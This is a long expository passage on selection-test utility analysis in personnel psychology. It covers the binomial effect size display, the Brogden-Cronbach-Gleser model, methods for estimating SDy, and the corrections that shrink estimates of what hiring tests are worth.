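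Another problem with holding r constant is that r already depends on the margins of the study it came from. McGrath and Meyer, in *When Effect Sizes Disagree* (2006), consider two groups whose averages differ by 0.80 standard deviations. If the groups are equal in size, r is 0.37. If one group makes up only 2% of the people studied, r is 0.11, though the averages differ by just as much. The display would show 68.5% against 31.5% in the first case and 55.5% against 44.5% in the second.

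This matters for the comparisons Rosenthal liked to draw. He set psychotherapy's 0.32 beside 0.23 from an early trial of the AIDS drug AZT and 0.034 from the aspirin trial. Doctors had also stopped the AZT trial because the benefit was so clear. The display makes psychotherapy look like the most powerful of these treatments. But aspirin comes last partly because few healthy doctors have heart attacks, which has nothing to do with how well aspirin works.

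The display has not caught on in medicine. Mark White asked about it on a mailing list for meta-analysts in *Binomial Effect Size Display?* (2017), complaining that authors used it to make disappointing results look bigger. The statistician Wolfgang Viechtbauer answered that he hardly ever saw it in practice. Michael Dewey added that people who run clinical trials report risk ratios, odds ratios or differences between averages, and he suspected that the display was a remedy for a problem created by using r.

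### A hiring test split at the median

Funder and Ozer suggest that an employer could use the display to calculate the payoff from a selection test. At r = 0.30, it shows 65 successes and 35 failures among every 100 people with high scores, which they call almost twice as many correct predictions as incorrect ones. The Taylor–Russell model, which assumes that test scores and job performance both follow bell curves, provides a direct check. If the firm hires the top half of candidates and half of all candidates would succeed, every margin is 50%, as the display requires.

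In this case the integral behind the Taylor–Russell tables has a simple solution. Write performance as rX + √(1 − r²)E, where X is the test score and E stands for everything the test misses. Both are in standard deviations and they are independent of each other, so a plot of E against X is a perfectly round cloud. The share of people in any wedge of a round cloud is just the wedge's angle divided by the full circle. The people hired, with X above zero, fill the right-hand half of the cloud, an angle of 180°. Those who also succeed fill a wedge of 90° plus the angle whose sine is r. Dividing one by the other gives

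success ratio = 0.5 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians.

For r = 0.3 the extra angle is 17.5°, and 107.5 ÷ 180 is 60%. The display's figures are higher throughout the usual range of validities:

| r | Success ratio in the display | Actual success ratio | Phi for the split table | r needed to reach the display's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 56% | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 60% | 0.19 | 0.45 |
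| 0.4 | 70% | 63% | 0.26 | 0.59 |

An employer who relies on the display and hires 100 people using a test with r = 0.3 will expect 15 more successes than chance would give. The actual number is about 10. Getting 15 would require a test with r = 0.45, a higher validity than any single method has in the revised list.

The gap arises because a validity coefficient uses the full range of scores and performance, and splitting candidates into "high" and "low" discards much of that information. The online text *Artificial Dichotomization* explains that splitting one normal variable at its median multiplies its correlation with another variable by about 0.80. Splitting both leaves about 0.64 of the original correlation, so r = 0.3 becomes a phi of 0.19. With 0.19, the display's rule gives the right answer, 60%. The rule's algebra is sound, but it needs the correlation between the variables after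 they are split, and the employer has the correlation between the original scores.

Funder and Ozer acknowledge the discrepancy in a footnote and suggest dividing r by three instead of two. This gives 57%, 60% and 63% for the three validities in the table, within half a point of the exact figures. The method fails for very strong correlations (a perfect test would get only 83%), but no employer has a test that strong.

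The display can also give a correct figure by coincidence. With r = 0.3 and a base rate of 50%, a firm that hires only the top quarter of candidates will see about 65% of them succeed, which matches the display. But 45% of the rejected candidates would have succeeded, whereas the display shows 35%. If the base rate is 80% and the firm hires the top half, the success rates are 87% for the people hired and 73% for those rejected. The display still shows 65% and 35%, because it doesn't account for the base rate or the selection ratio.

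### When the display is fair to use

The display is a close approximation for a genuine two-by-two table if the groups are similar in size and the outcome is neither rare nor nearly universal. With equal groups, it overstates the difference in success rates by less than a tenth when 30% to 70% of people overall succeed. The actual rates are still better if the study reports them. With very unequal groups, the display can understate the difference. If only 10% of people receive a treatment, half of everyone recovers and r is 0.3, the real recovery rates are 95% with treatment and 45% without it, but the display shows 65% and 35%.

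The display is also a fair way to show why r² is a poor guide to importance, provided the caption says the 50% margins are invented. Randolph and Edmondson defend it for this reason, and also recommend it for presenting a meta-analysis that reports an average effect but no counts of successes and failures. One of them had told a group planning an after-school programme that such programmes raised achievement by 0.13 standard deviations, and repeated explanations and diagrams left the group baffled. They understood at once when the presenter used the display to say that 53.5% of students improved in the after-school condition, and they said they should have seen it in the first place.

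Their relief is understandable, but the meta-analysis had not counted how many students improved, and the audience was using the figure to decide whether to start a programme. A more careful presenter could have said, just as clearly, that if half of all students reach some standard, about 52.6% of those in a programme will reach it, compared with 47.4% of the others. The reported effect would produce these rates, assuming bell curves and equal groups. The audience would still need to ask how many of their own students reach the standard now.

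## Federal programmers and the value of a test in dollars

An employer that knows how many more of its hires will succeed if it uses a test still has to decide whether the extra successes are worth the cost. Brogden published a formula for this in 1949, and Cronbach and Gleser extended it in 1957. The resulting Brogden–Cronbach–Gleser model treats performance as a matter of degree, assigns it a dollar value and subtracts the cost of the test.

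Psychologists made little use of the formula for 30 years. It requires SDy, the standard deviation across candidates of the yearly value of their work, which firms' accounts do not show. *The Utility of Selection for Military and Civilian Jobs* (Zeidner and Johnson, 1989) describes an early attempt to estimate this spread by a psychologist named Roche, who studied 291 drill operators in a heavy-equipment factory. The operators worked on about 2,500 different parts, and Roche had to trace the profit on a sample of 275. He concluded that the value of an operator's work had a standard deviation of 59 cents an hour, but admitted that the figure depended on many arbitrary allocations.

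In 1979 Frank Schmidt, John Hunter, McKenzie and Muldrow estimated SDy, the standard deviation of job performance in dollars, by asking supervisors. They used the answers to calculate that one year's use of a test for computer programmers in the US government would be worth tens of millions of dollars. Researchers had produced only five studies estimating SDy between 1953 and 1978, but produced 29 in the next ten years.

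### From a test score to a sum of money

Let X be a candidate's test score, in standard deviations from the mean of all candidates, and let V be the yearly value of the candidate's work in dollars. The model assumes that the average value rises in a straight line with the score:

V = μ + bX + e.

Here μ is the average value across all candidates, and e is the part of a candidate's value that the test doesn't predict, which averages zero at every score. The slope b equals the correlation r times the standard deviation of the outcome, divided by that of the predictor. The predictor's standard deviation is 1 and the outcome's is SDy, so b = r × SDy. If r is 0.3 and SDy is $10,000, a candidate who scores one standard deviation higher than another will produce $3,000 more a year on average.

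The errors average out over the candidates the firm chooses, so the average value of a hire is μ + r × SDy × i, where i is the selection intensity. Choosing at random would give μ, so the gain per hire per year is r × SDy × i.

For a bell curve, i is φ(x_c) ÷ p, the curve's height at the cutoff divided by the selection ratio. The curve's slope at any score x is −x times its height, so adding up x times the height over all scores above the cutoff gives the height at the cutoff. Dividing that total by p gives the average score above the cutoff. When a firm hires half its applicants, i is 0.399 ÷ 0.5, or 0.80.

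A firm that has its applicants' scores can average them directly instead of assuming they follow a bell curve. The main remaining assumption is that test scores and job performance have a straight-line relationship, which seems safe. Brogden spent part of the 1960s looking for curved relationships in large military samples. Some curves fitted the original data impressively, but none predicted better than a straight line in new samples.

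The last steps are to multiply by the number of hires, N, and their average years of service, T, and to subtract the cost of testing. The firm pays the cost per applicant, C, for everyone it tests, which is N ÷ p people:

total gain = N × T × r × SDy × φ(x_c)/p − C × N/p.

Because utility depends on r times SDy, a weak test for one job can be worth more than a strong test for another. Hunter and Schmidt gave the example of a test for systems analysts with r = 0.20 and a test for janitors with r = 0.60. They put SDy at $25,000 for the analysts and $2,000 for the janitors. With a selection intensity of 1, the analyst test is worth $5,000 per hire per year and the janitor test $1,200.

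Cabrera and Raju, in *Utility Analysis* (2001), attribute such differences in SDy to how much freedom people have in doing a job and how much the firm's income depends on the job being done well. Two workers on an assembly line have little freedom, so they will produce much the same amount whatever their abilities, whereas two leaders of an advertising team may get very different results.

### Brogden's proportion, and how many people to test

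Brogden's earlier result, that r is the fraction of the maximum possible gain that a test achieves, now follows easily. A perfect predictor has r = 1 and gains SDy × i per hire, while the actual test gains r × SDy × i. The ratio of the actual gain to the perfect predictor's gain is therefore r, whatever the job and however selective the firm, provided that test scores and performance have distributions of the same shape.

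In 1973, Schmidt and Hoffman checked this against a hospital's accounts. They calculated what turnover among nurse's aides cost the hospital, then compared the savings from a selection method with the savings that Brogden's proportion predicted. The two figures were close, even where the data did not meet the model's statistical assumptions. Turnover is only one part of an employee's value, but accountants can measure it.

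For a simple decision to hire or reject, Cronbach and Gleser's equations agree with Brogden's. According to Roach, the differences were that they wrote the cost of testing into the equations and counted the gain per applicant where Brogden had counted it per hire. They also extended the model to firms that place people in different jobs or test them in several stages. For a firm with a fixed number of vacancies, they worked out how many applicants it should test. It should keep adding applicants until

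φ(x_c) − p × x_c = C ÷ (r × SDy).

The left-hand side is the average amount by which one more applicant would beat the cutoff, counting those who fall short as zero. It shrinks as the firm becomes more selective, because fewer applicants beat a higher cutoff. Multiplying it by r × SDy gives the money the firm can expect to gain from testing one more person, and the firm should stop testing when that gain equals the cost of the test.

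Suppose r is 0.3, SDy is $10,000 and the benefit lasts one year. If it costs $100 to recruit and test each applicant, the firm should test about 13 people for each vacancy. At $500 each, it should test fewer than four. Brogden advised keeping the right-hand side of the equation below 0.10 and preferably below 0.05. It is 0.03 when each applicant costs $100, which meets this standard, but 0.17 when each costs $500.

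### One year's intake of programmers

The Programmer Aptitude Test was meant for people entering the lower programmer grades, since agencies chose senior programmers by experience. Federal agencies hired an average of 618 programmers a year at those grades, and these programmers stayed for an average of 9.69 years. Schmidt and his colleagues put the test's validity at 0.76, SDy at $10,413 and the cost of testing at $10 per applicant. They could not find out how selective the agencies were, so they tried selection ratios from 0.05 to 0.80.

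At a selection ratio of 0.50, the formula gives

618 × 9.69 × 0.76 × $10,413 × 0.798 = about $37.8 million.

The 1979 results table gives a gain of $37.6 million, half a percent less than $37.8 million. Testing 1,236 applicants would cost $12,360, too little to affect the rounded total. The $37.8 million is how much more one year's hires would be worth over their whole service than hires chosen at random. It isn't adjusted for taxes or for the lower value of money that arrives years later. The 1979 table gives a gain of $22.8 million when the test replaces a hiring method with a validity of 0.30.

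The validity of 0.76, which includes the usual upward corrections, is far above the range this report considers and above even the composite of six predictors in the revised estimates. The next table changes only r. The figures are in millions of dollars, before subtracting testing costs.

| r | Top 5% chosen | Top 20% chosen | Top 50% chosen | Top 80% chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25.7 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 4.4 |
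| 0.3 | 38.6 | 26.2 | 14.9 | 6.5 |
| 0.4 | 51.5 | 34.9 | 19.9 | 8.7 |
| 0.76 | 97.8 | 66.3 | 37.8 | 16.6 |

An ordinary test with r = 0.3 is worth $14.9 million to agencies that hire half their applicants, or about $2,500 per programmer per year. This is about 40% of the original estimate, but still more than a thousand times the cost of the test. The test would cover its $10 fee even if SDy were only $9 a year. If the agencies could hire the top 5% of applicants, it would be worth slightly more than the test with a validity of 0.76 is when they hire half.

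Some of the other inputs are generous too. The calculation assumes that agencies hire strictly from the top score down and that everybody accepts. If half of those offered a job turn it down, an agency that planned to hire the top 10% has to make offers to the top 20%, and the gain from the 0.76 test falls from $82.8 million to $66.0 million. Supervisors also estimated SDy for programmers at grades 9 to 11, whereas new hires entered at grades 5 to 9 and could take two or three years to reach the level those estimates described. On the other hand, the supervisors were judging current employees, who probably differ from one another less than applicants do, and this would make their estimate of SDy too low.

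In 1986, Schmidt, Hunter and two colleagues measured part of the gain directly by comparing the job performance of federal employees who had entered by a written ability test with that of employees who had entered by other routes, such as internal promotion. The 673 subjects were tax officers, customs inspectors and benefit claims examiners, and the measures of performance were work samples, job knowledge tests and supervisors' ratings. The test-selected employees performed better by 0.49 standard deviations, after a correction for measurement error. A test with r = 0.3 would produce that gain over random choice if agencies hired the top 13% of applicants. The employees had not been randomly assigned to the routes, so some of the gap may come from other differences between the groups. But the gap is large enough to make the formula's predictions for modest tests look reasonable.

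### Asking supervisors what a better programmer is worth

The figure of $10,413 came from a questionnaire that 105 supervisors in ten agencies completed. Each estimated the yearly value to the agency of an average programmer's products and services. They did the same for a "superior" programmer, better than 85% of the others, and for a "low-performing" one, better than only 15%. The instructions suggested thinking about what an outside firm would charge for the work.

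On a bell curve, the 85th percentile lies almost exactly one standard deviation above the mean, and the 15th percentile almost exactly one below it. Each supervisor's answers therefore give two estimates of SDy. The mean difference was $10,871 between a superior and an average programmer, and $9,955 between an average and a low-performing one. The final estimate of SDy is the mean of the two. Their similarity suggests that the supervisors had a roughly symmetrical curve in mind, as the method requires.

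Supervisors' estimates of the upper difference varied widely, with a standard deviation of $17,064, which is larger than the average estimate. The average is still fairly stable because there were so many supervisors, and its margin of error is about $3,300 either way. Schmidt and his colleagues relied on this, telling the supervisors that estimates that were too high and too low would tend to cancel out. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from one person to the next. If most supervisors think of a contractor's fee that includes overheads and profit, asking more supervisors will not correct the result.

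In a 1983 study of insurance sales staff, Bobko, Karren and Parkington compared supervisors' estimates with the company's records of yearly sales, in which the standard deviation across 92 staff was $52,300. They asked supervisors to estimate sales at the same percentiles. On average, the answers of the 13 supervisors they tabulated implied a standard deviation of $59,300 from the lower half of the curve and $54,600 from the upper half, both close to the recorded figure. But the individual supervisors' figures for the upper half ranged from $5,900 to $182,000.

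The researchers then asked for the overall value of each employee's work, as Schmidt's questionnaire had done, and the averages dropped to $4,700 and $6,400. Sales differ from value to the company, so the two sets of figures should differ, but a factor of about ten is hard to explain that way. The researchers asked the supervisors how they had arrived at the second set of answers, and all of them mentioned salary.

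The method works poorly for some jobs. When Eaton, Wing and Mitchell tried it for army tank commanders in 1985, 12% of the people they asked refused to put a dollar value on combat performance. One group's answers implied an SDy of $20,000, and another's implied $60,000. The researchers got more consistent answers by asking how many tanks with superior commanders would equal a company of 17 with average ones. The typical answer was nine. If an average commander costs $30,000 a year, a superior one is then worth 17/9 of that, or $56,700, and SDy is the difference, $26,700.

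### Rules based on salary

In 1982 Hunter and Schmidt suggested that employers who could not run a survey set SDy at 40% of average salary. They thought the true figure usually lay between 40% and 70%. Their own surveys gave 55% for programmers and 60% for budget analysts. Estimates from six earlier studies of jobs such as clerk, grocery worker and drill operator averaged only 16%, but Hunter and Schmidt argued that these were too low because some counted only part of performance, such as how long people stayed.

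The rule therefore depends on the supervisor questionnaire and is not an independent check on it. Production records give some separate support. Schmidt and Hunter found that in jobs without piece rates, the standard deviation of workers' output is about 20% of average output. Wages in the US economy came to about 57% of the value of output, so 20% of output equals about 35% of wages.

A single percentage probably doesn't suit every job, however. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch later found that the standard deviation of output is 19% of the average in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex jobs and 48% in very complex ones. If wages are 57% of output in all of them, those figures equal 33%, 56% and 84% of salary. The 55% that supervisors gave for programmers is then about right for moderately complex work, and 40% is somewhat high for the simplest jobs.

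Wayne Cascio and a colleague, Ramos, developed a more laborious method that also starts from salary, the Cascio–Ramos estimate of performance in dollars (CREPID). The analyst lists a job's main activities, weights each by the time it takes and its importance, and divides the average salary among them by weight. Supervisors then rate every employee on every activity, on a scale from 0 to 200 where 100 is average. The analyst treats each rating as a percentage, multiplies it by that activity's share of the salary, and adds the results to get the dollar value of the employee's work.

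Suppose a job pays $40,000 and has two activities, weighted 60% and 40%. An employee who rates 120 on the first and 90 on the second is worth $28,800 plus $14,400, or $43,200. SDy is the standard deviation of these totals across all employees.

Managers can follow every step, and supervisors only have to rate people they know, which is more familiar than estimating the dollar value of an imaginary programmer. But the method assumes that the average employee is worth exactly what the firm pays, and the result depends on a rating scale whose end points are arbitrary. One critic, Simonet, calculated that supervisors who used the scale exactly as intended would produce an SDy of almost 70% of salary in any job.

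Greer and Cascio compared the methods at a soft-drink company in 1987, using 62 salesmen who delivered along fixed routes and earned an average of $26,585. They also built a cost-accounting estimate from each salesman's contribution to profit.

| Method | SDy | Share of average salary |
|---|---|---|
| Cost accounting | $15,864 | 60% |
| Supervisors' percentile estimates | $14,636 | 55% |
| 40% rule | $10,634 | 40% |
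| CREPID | $8,988 | 34% |

The supervisors' estimate came within 8% of the accounting estimate, which is the best single piece of evidence for the 1979 method. The accounting estimate is not wholly objective, since somebody had to judge how much a salesman influences sales on his route. CREPID gave 57% of the accounting figure, the same as the ratio of wages to output in the economy. That suggests CREPID measures much the same differences between people but values them at what the firm pays in wages rather than what customers pay for the output.

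Other comparisons show a similar pattern. Cabrera and Raju report that CREPID and the 40% rule usually agree and that supervisors' percentile estimates are much higher. *Continuous and monetary utility* puts the typical gap at a factor of 1.8. The gap was wider for the tank commanders, where the 40% rule gave $12,000 and a method based on the cost of running a tank gave $60,000.

### Reading SDy from a retailer's profits

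All these methods except cost accounting depend on somebody's opinion of what work is worth, or on the assumption that pay reflects it. Becker and Huselid (1992), in *Direct Estimates of SDy and the Implications for Utility Analysis*, estimated the value of performance from a company's profits instead. They used complete performance ratings for 88 department managers in 58 shops of a home-products chain to estimate how much a shop's profit, as a share of its sales, rose with its manager's rating.

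Each extra point on the rating scale was associated with a rise of 0.092 in the ratio of profit to sales. The ratings had a standard deviation of 0.27, so a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a rise of about 0.025. With average sales of $646,166 per shop, this puts SDy at $16,154 a year, or 74% of the average manager's salary. The ratings had a reliability of 0.74, and noise in a predictor flattens the estimated slope. Correcting for this raised SDy to $21,970, or 100% of salary. Both figures are above the 40% to 70% range that Hunter and Schmidt had proposed, and both are net of the costs of earning the extra income.

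The evidence behind them is thin. The margin of error around the uncorrected estimate runs from below zero to about 170% of salary. Becker and Huselid argue that the relationship would have been statistically significant with error-free ratings, but correcting the slope for rating error does not make the data more precise.

They acknowledge two other problems. Each shop had five department managers, and the data generally covered only one of them. If some shops hire good managers throughout, the profit that seems to come from one person is the work of five. In the extreme case, SDy would be a fifth as large, or 15% to 20% of salary. Supervisors may also have given higher ratings to managers whose shops were doing well for other reasons, such as a competitor closing. The official profit figures came out after the ratings, but staff would have had a fair idea of them.

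The result is useful mainly as a sign that 40% is not obviously too high for managers. It cannot establish whether 40% is right, because its plausible range includes nearly every estimate from the other methods.

### What the disagreement does to the estimate

For the federal programmers, the SDy of $10,413 was about 55% of salary. With that SDy, r = 0.3 and half the applicants hired, the test is worth $14.9 million for one year's intake. Its value is about $11 million if SDy is 40% of salary, $19 million if it is 70%, and $27 million if it is 100%. Varying r from 0.2 to 0.4 as well widens the range to $7–36 million.

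An agency deciding whether to spend $12,360 on testing can ignore this fivefold uncertainty, because testing is worth the money at either end of the range. The size of the estimate matters more when people use it to justify policy. In the early 1980s, Hunter calculated that employers who hired through the US Employment Service, a public job-placement agency, could gain about $80 billion a year if the Service referred people by their scores on an aptitude test. He assumed a validity of 0.5, an SDy of 40% of wages and a selection ratio of one in ten. The resulting gain was 35% of wages for four million workers, who stayed in the job for an average of 3.6 years.

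In *Evaluation of Economic Claims*, a committee of the US National Research Council reworked the calculation. It thought a validity of 0.2 was more realistic given employers' own screening, and that an SDy of 20% of wages better suited the mostly simple jobs the service filled. It also used a less extreme selection ratio. No single change was dramatic, but because the factors are multiplied together, the gain fell to 5.6% of wages, or $13 billion, and then to just under $11 billion after discounting.

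The selection ratio was the weakest input. Hunter's figure implied that the top tenth of applicants would work and the other nine tenths would not. But most of the rejected applicants would find jobs elsewhere, and hiring these lower scorers would reduce other employers' output. If nine out of ten applicants eventually find work, the committee's estimate drops to $1.5 billion. Schmidt and his colleagues had similarly warned in 1979 that if there are only as many programmers as jobs, every employer that hires a better one leaves a worse one for another employer. Testing can raise the output of a whole economy only by putting people in jobs where their abilities make more difference, and the formula for a single employer does not measure that gain.

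## Secretaries at one plant and the corrections that shrink an estimate

The $37.8 million estimate for the federal programmers compares the test with choosing applicants at random, which hardly any employer does. Sturman and Judge (1995), in *Utility Analysis for Multiple Selection Devices and Multiple Outcomes*, cite figures showing that 97% of organisations check references and 81% hold interviews. An employer that already has a way of choosing needs to know how much adding the new test would improve its choices. Sturman and Judge calculated this for secretaries at a plant in the American Midwest. Their estimate of what two new tests would be worth over ten years fell from $1.4 million to about $118,000.

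Each year the plant hired about 20 secretaries from 600 applicants, and those hired stayed an average of six years. It already used six tests of office skills: typing, checking, coding, filing, grammar and punctuation. The question was whether to add one or both of two 12-minute mental-ability tests, the Test of Learning Ability and the Wonderlic Personnel Test. In a validity study, 296 current secretaries took all eight tests. The company had an overall performance rating for each secretary and separate ratings on nine dimensions, including handling stress, attention to detail, writing and computer skills.

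Hiring 20 people from 600 applicants gives a selection ratio of 0.033 and a selection intensity of 2.23. Sturman and Judge set SDy at 40% of starting pay, or about $6,000. Including the staff time to give and score it, the Test of Learning Ability costs about $1,640 a year and the Wonderlic about $1,310. Using both costs $2,957, or less than $5 per applicant.

### What a new test adds to the old ones

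Each ability test correlates 0.29 with the overall rating. Using either one instead of hiring at random therefore gains 20 × 2.23 × 0.29 × $6,000, or $77,604, in the first year, which leaves about $76,000 after costs. The two tests together have a validity of 0.38 and are worth $98,732.

But the six office tests already have a combined validity of 0.33. Adding the Wonderlic raises this to 0.38, adding the Test of Learning Ability raises it to 0.34, and adding both raises it to 0.40. Only these increases count as a benefit of the new tests:

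| Added to the six office tests | Increase in r | Value in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Learning Ability | 0.01 | $1,034 |
| Wonderlic Personnel Test | 0.05 | $12,066 |
| Both | 0.07 | $15,776 |

For the pair, the comparison with random hiring gives more than six times the right answer.

The two ability tests are equally valid on their own, yet one adds five times as much as the other. The reason is overlap with the existing tests. If two predictors have validities r₁ and r₂ and correlate r₁₂ with each other, the validity R of their best-weighted composite is given by

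R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) ÷ (1 − r₁₂²).

If we treat the six office tests as a single score with a validity of 0.33, adding a new test with a validity of 0.29 would raise the validity by 0.11 if the two were uncorrelated, by 0.06 if they correlated 0.25, by 0.03 at 0.50, and not at all at 0.88. The Test of Learning Ability presumably measures much of what the office tests cover.

When researchers fit the weights to a sample, even a worthless test appears to improve prediction. With 296 people and six tests already in the battery, a worthless test would add about 0.005 on average, so an increase of 0.01 is hard to distinguish from chance. The increase of 0.07 for the pair is well beyond chance.

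Overlap between tests can also help. Sturman and Judge repeat a textbook example in which one test has a validity of 0.60, a second has a validity of zero, and the two correlate 0.50. The formula gives a composite validity of 0.69. The second test measures something that affects scores on the first but is unrelated to performance, and subtracting it makes the first test a better predictor. An employer therefore can't judge a new test by its validity alone, whether that is high or low.

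### Earlier studies that ignored the interview

Sturman and Judge also re-examined published utility analyses. A 1991 review had summarised 42 of them, and seven authors had compared a new test with an interview. None of the seven had calculated what the test would add if the employer kept the interview, as most employers would. They also hadn't reported the correlation between the test and the interview, so Sturman and Judge tried values of 0, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

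Measuring the test against random hiring overstated the value of adding it to the interview by 84% on average, excluding one case in which the assumed correlation implied a combined validity of 0.95. Correcting an 84% overestimate means cutting it by 46%, which is a large correction but much smaller than the one for the secretaries, who already took six tests. Adding the test to the interview still paid for itself in every example. In 16 of 27 calculations, however, using both was worth no more than using only the better of the two, which suggests that some employers could have saved money by dropping the weaker method.

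If the new test replaces the old method, the increase in validity is simply the new r minus the old one, and the employer also saves what the old method cost. In an example from *Continuous and monetary utility*, a firm hires 100 people for three years, with an SDy of $50,000 and a selection ratio of 0.20. A test with r = 0.35 is worth $7.27 million compared with random hiring, but $3.07 million compared with a procedure with r = 0.20. The guide calls this a reduction of "approximately 40%", but it is 58%.

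The same sentence in the guide cites a later study, Sturman (2000), for an average reduction of 59% across the published literature. *Implications of utility analysis adjustments for estimates of human resource intervention value* reviews the whole range of corrections, not only the change of baseline. Its summary gives no average, so the 59% is second-hand, from a guide that miscalculates its own example. Sturman concludes that the corrections have a large effect and that human resources programmes do not always produce a positive return.

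### Nine kinds of performance

A single overall rating may not reflect what a particular office needs from a secretary. Sturman and Judge replaced the overall rating with a weighted sum of the nine ratings. The employer sets these weights in advance from a job analysis. The statistician then finds the test weights that maximize the test composite's correlation with that sum.

With equal weights on all nine dimensions, the office tests have a validity of 0.38 instead of 0.33, which leaves less for the new tests to add. The increase in validity from the pair drops from 0.07 to 0.04, and their first-year value drops from $15,776 to $7,748. The Test of Learning Ability adds no validity to two decimal places, so using it loses the $1,642 it costs.

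The second set of weights describes a fast-paced, less organised office. Handling stress, adapting to change and attention to detail count four times as much as administrative skills, customer service, writing and proofreading, with computer and numerical skills in between. With these weights, the pair adds 0.03. A third set reverses the priorities, and the increase returns to 0.04. Sturman and Judge suggest that the weights made little difference because the nine ratings are related to one another. A criterion such as absenteeism or staff turnover might have changed the result more.

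### Variable costs, taxes and discounting

In 1983 the management scholar John Boudreau argued that the standard formula overstates a test's value because it leaves out three things that firms routinely count when they judge other investments. If Δr is the increase in validity, i the selection intensity and d the discount rate, the corrected value of one group of hires is

N × Δr × SDy × i × (1 − V) × (1 − TAX) × D − total testing cost × (1 − TAX),

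where D is the sum of 1 ÷ (1 + d)^t over each year t that the hires stay.

V is the share of the extra output spent on costs that rise with output, such as sales commissions, benefits and raw materials. (Some writers equivalently make V negative and put 1 + V in the formula.) TAX is the tax rate on the extra profit. D replaces the number of years because money that arrives later is worth less today. At a 10% discount rate, a dollar received in two years is worth 83 cents now.

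In *Investing in People*, Cascio and Boudreau (2011) apply the formula to the federal programmers, with SDy converted to $38,613 in 2010 prices. Because the government pays no tax, they calculate the gain for a private employer instead. Variable costs of 5% and a tax rate of 45% reduce the effective SDy to $20,175. Discounting at 10% reduces 9.69 years of service to the equivalent of 6.03. Together the three corrections lower the estimate by 67%.

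Taxes matter less than that figure suggests. Testing costs are deductible, so (1 − TAX) multiplies both the benefit and the cost, and a tax can shrink a gain without turning it into a loss. Variable costs and discounting, however, can make a marginal test unprofitable because they reduce the benefit but not the cost of testing new applicants.

Variable costs can also be much higher than 5%. In another example from *Continuous and monetary utility*, they are 70% of the extra output, and a test that raises validity by 0.15 is worth $579,000 over four years. At 5%, the same test would be worth about $2.0 million. The right V depends on what SDy measures. If SDy comes from sales, V should cover all the costs of making those sales. The retailer study estimated SDy from profit, which is already net of costs, so a further deduction would count them twice.

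### Hiring every year

Another of Boudreau's corrections usually raises the estimate. The original formula values one year's intake, but a firm that adopts a test normally keeps using it. The number of employees chosen by the test then grows until as many of them leave each year as are hired. Cascio and Boudreau give the example of a firm that hires 100 people a year and loses 10 of them in the second year, 15 in the third and 20 in the fourth. By the fourth year it has 355 employees chosen by the test, and all of them contribute to that year's gain.

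For the programmers, Cascio and Boudreau assume that agencies use the test for 15 years and that each intake of 618 stays for ten. The number of programmers hired using the test rises to 6,180, stays there for six years and then declines as the last intakes leave. They put the total at $286 million after variable costs, taxes and discounting, though the inputs they list give about $410 million. Both figures are well above the $148 million they quote for a single intake without those corrections.

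The larger figure is the value of 15 years of testing instead of one, so it does not mean that the test is better than the original study found. Each intake is still worth 67% less than the uncorrected formula implies. A firm deciding whether to adopt a test permanently needs the larger total, while a firm comparing it with other ways to spend this year's budget may care more about the value per intake.

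Sturman and Judge took repeated hiring into account when they extended the secretaries' figures to ten years. They applied a 45% tax rate and a 10% discount rate but no variable costs. The table gives the resulting values:

| Basis of the estimate | Test of Learning Ability | Wonderlic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against random hiring | $1,106,810 | $1,108,169 | $1,447,468 |
| Added to the six tests, overall rating | $32,293 | $187,155 | $257,824 |
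| Added, nine ratings weighted equally | −$6,082 | $110,404 | $142,697 |
| Added, fast-paced office | $5,431 | $72,028 | $104,321 |
| Added, reversed weights | $5,431 | $148,779 | $142,697 |
| Fast-paced office, with declined offers and probation | $3,144 | $109,064 | $118,358 |

The change of baseline is by far the largest correction, removing $1.19 million of the original $1.45 million. All the later corrections together remove another $139,000.

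The corrections also affect which tests the plant should buy. Adding the Test of Learning Ability to the Wonderlic seems to be worth $339,000 when the comparison is with random hiring. When the calculation includes the six office tests, the addition is worth $71,000 at most, and with the reversed weights the plant would do slightly better to buy the Wonderlic alone.

The ten-year totals are probably a little high. Sturman and Judge put staff turnover at 20 people in 296 a year, or about 7%. That implies secretaries stay for about 15 years, but Sturman and Judge report six. The benefits would be about 5% lower if every secretary left after exactly six years, and about a quarter lower if a sixth of them left each year.

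### Declined offers and probation

The last row of the table adds two more corrections. The first accounts for candidates who decline the job, which forces the firm to go further down its list. Kevin Murphy analysed this problem in 1986. Sturman and Judge assumed that 70% of offers are accepted, so the plant would need to make about 29 offers to fill 20 posts. If candidates declined at random, the selection intensity would fall from 2.23 to about 2.08, and the benefit would fall by roughly 6%.

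Better candidates probably have more offers to choose from, which makes the loss larger. Sturman and Judge followed Murphy's example and assumed a correlation of −0.20 between a candidate's quality and the chance of accepting. They had no data on this from the plant and knew of no research that measured it.

The second correction is for probation, assuming that the plant dismisses anyone whose performance after one year is more than one standard deviation below average. If performance follows a bell curve, this removes 16% of people and raises the average of those who remain by 0.29 standard deviations, even without a test. Cascio and Boudreau note that a trial period generally makes a test less valuable, because the firm soon corrects its hiring mistakes. But the firm has to pay and train people it later dismisses, so a test that avoids some of those hires still saves money.

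In the secretaries' case, the two corrections together raised the value of the pair from $104,321 to $118,358. This rise is too small to interpret because the first figure depends on a validity increase of 0.03, which is rounded to two decimals, and rounding alone could move the ten-year value by $19,000 either way. Sturman (2001) later published a version of the study under the same title, and it also concludes that accounting for several tests and several outcomes reduces the estimates dramatically.

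### How low SDy could fall

After all these corrections, the estimate still rests on an SDy of $6,000 that comes from a rule of thumb. An analyst can avoid defending that number by using break-even analysis, which sets the benefit equal to the cost and solves for SDy. The result is the lowest SDy at which the test covers its cost. If every plausible estimate is higher, the test is worth buying, as it was for the federal programmers.

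For one year's benefit, before taxes and variable costs, the break-even value is

total testing cost ÷ (N × i × Δr).

The break-even value for adding both ability tests to the six office tests, judged by the overall rating, is $2,957 ÷ (20 × 2.23 × 0.07), or $947. That is about 6% of a secretary's starting pay, well below the 16% average in the early studies that Hunter and Schmidt considered too low. With the fast-paced office's increase of 0.03, the break-even value rises to $2,210, or 15% of pay. Both figures count only the first year. If the secretaries stay for six years and the plant discounts at 10%, the break-even values fall to about $220 and $510.

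The same method works for any other uncertain input. If SDy is $6,000, the two tests cover their cost in the first year as long as they raise validity by at least 0.011. The estimated increases of 0.03 to 0.07 are all above that.

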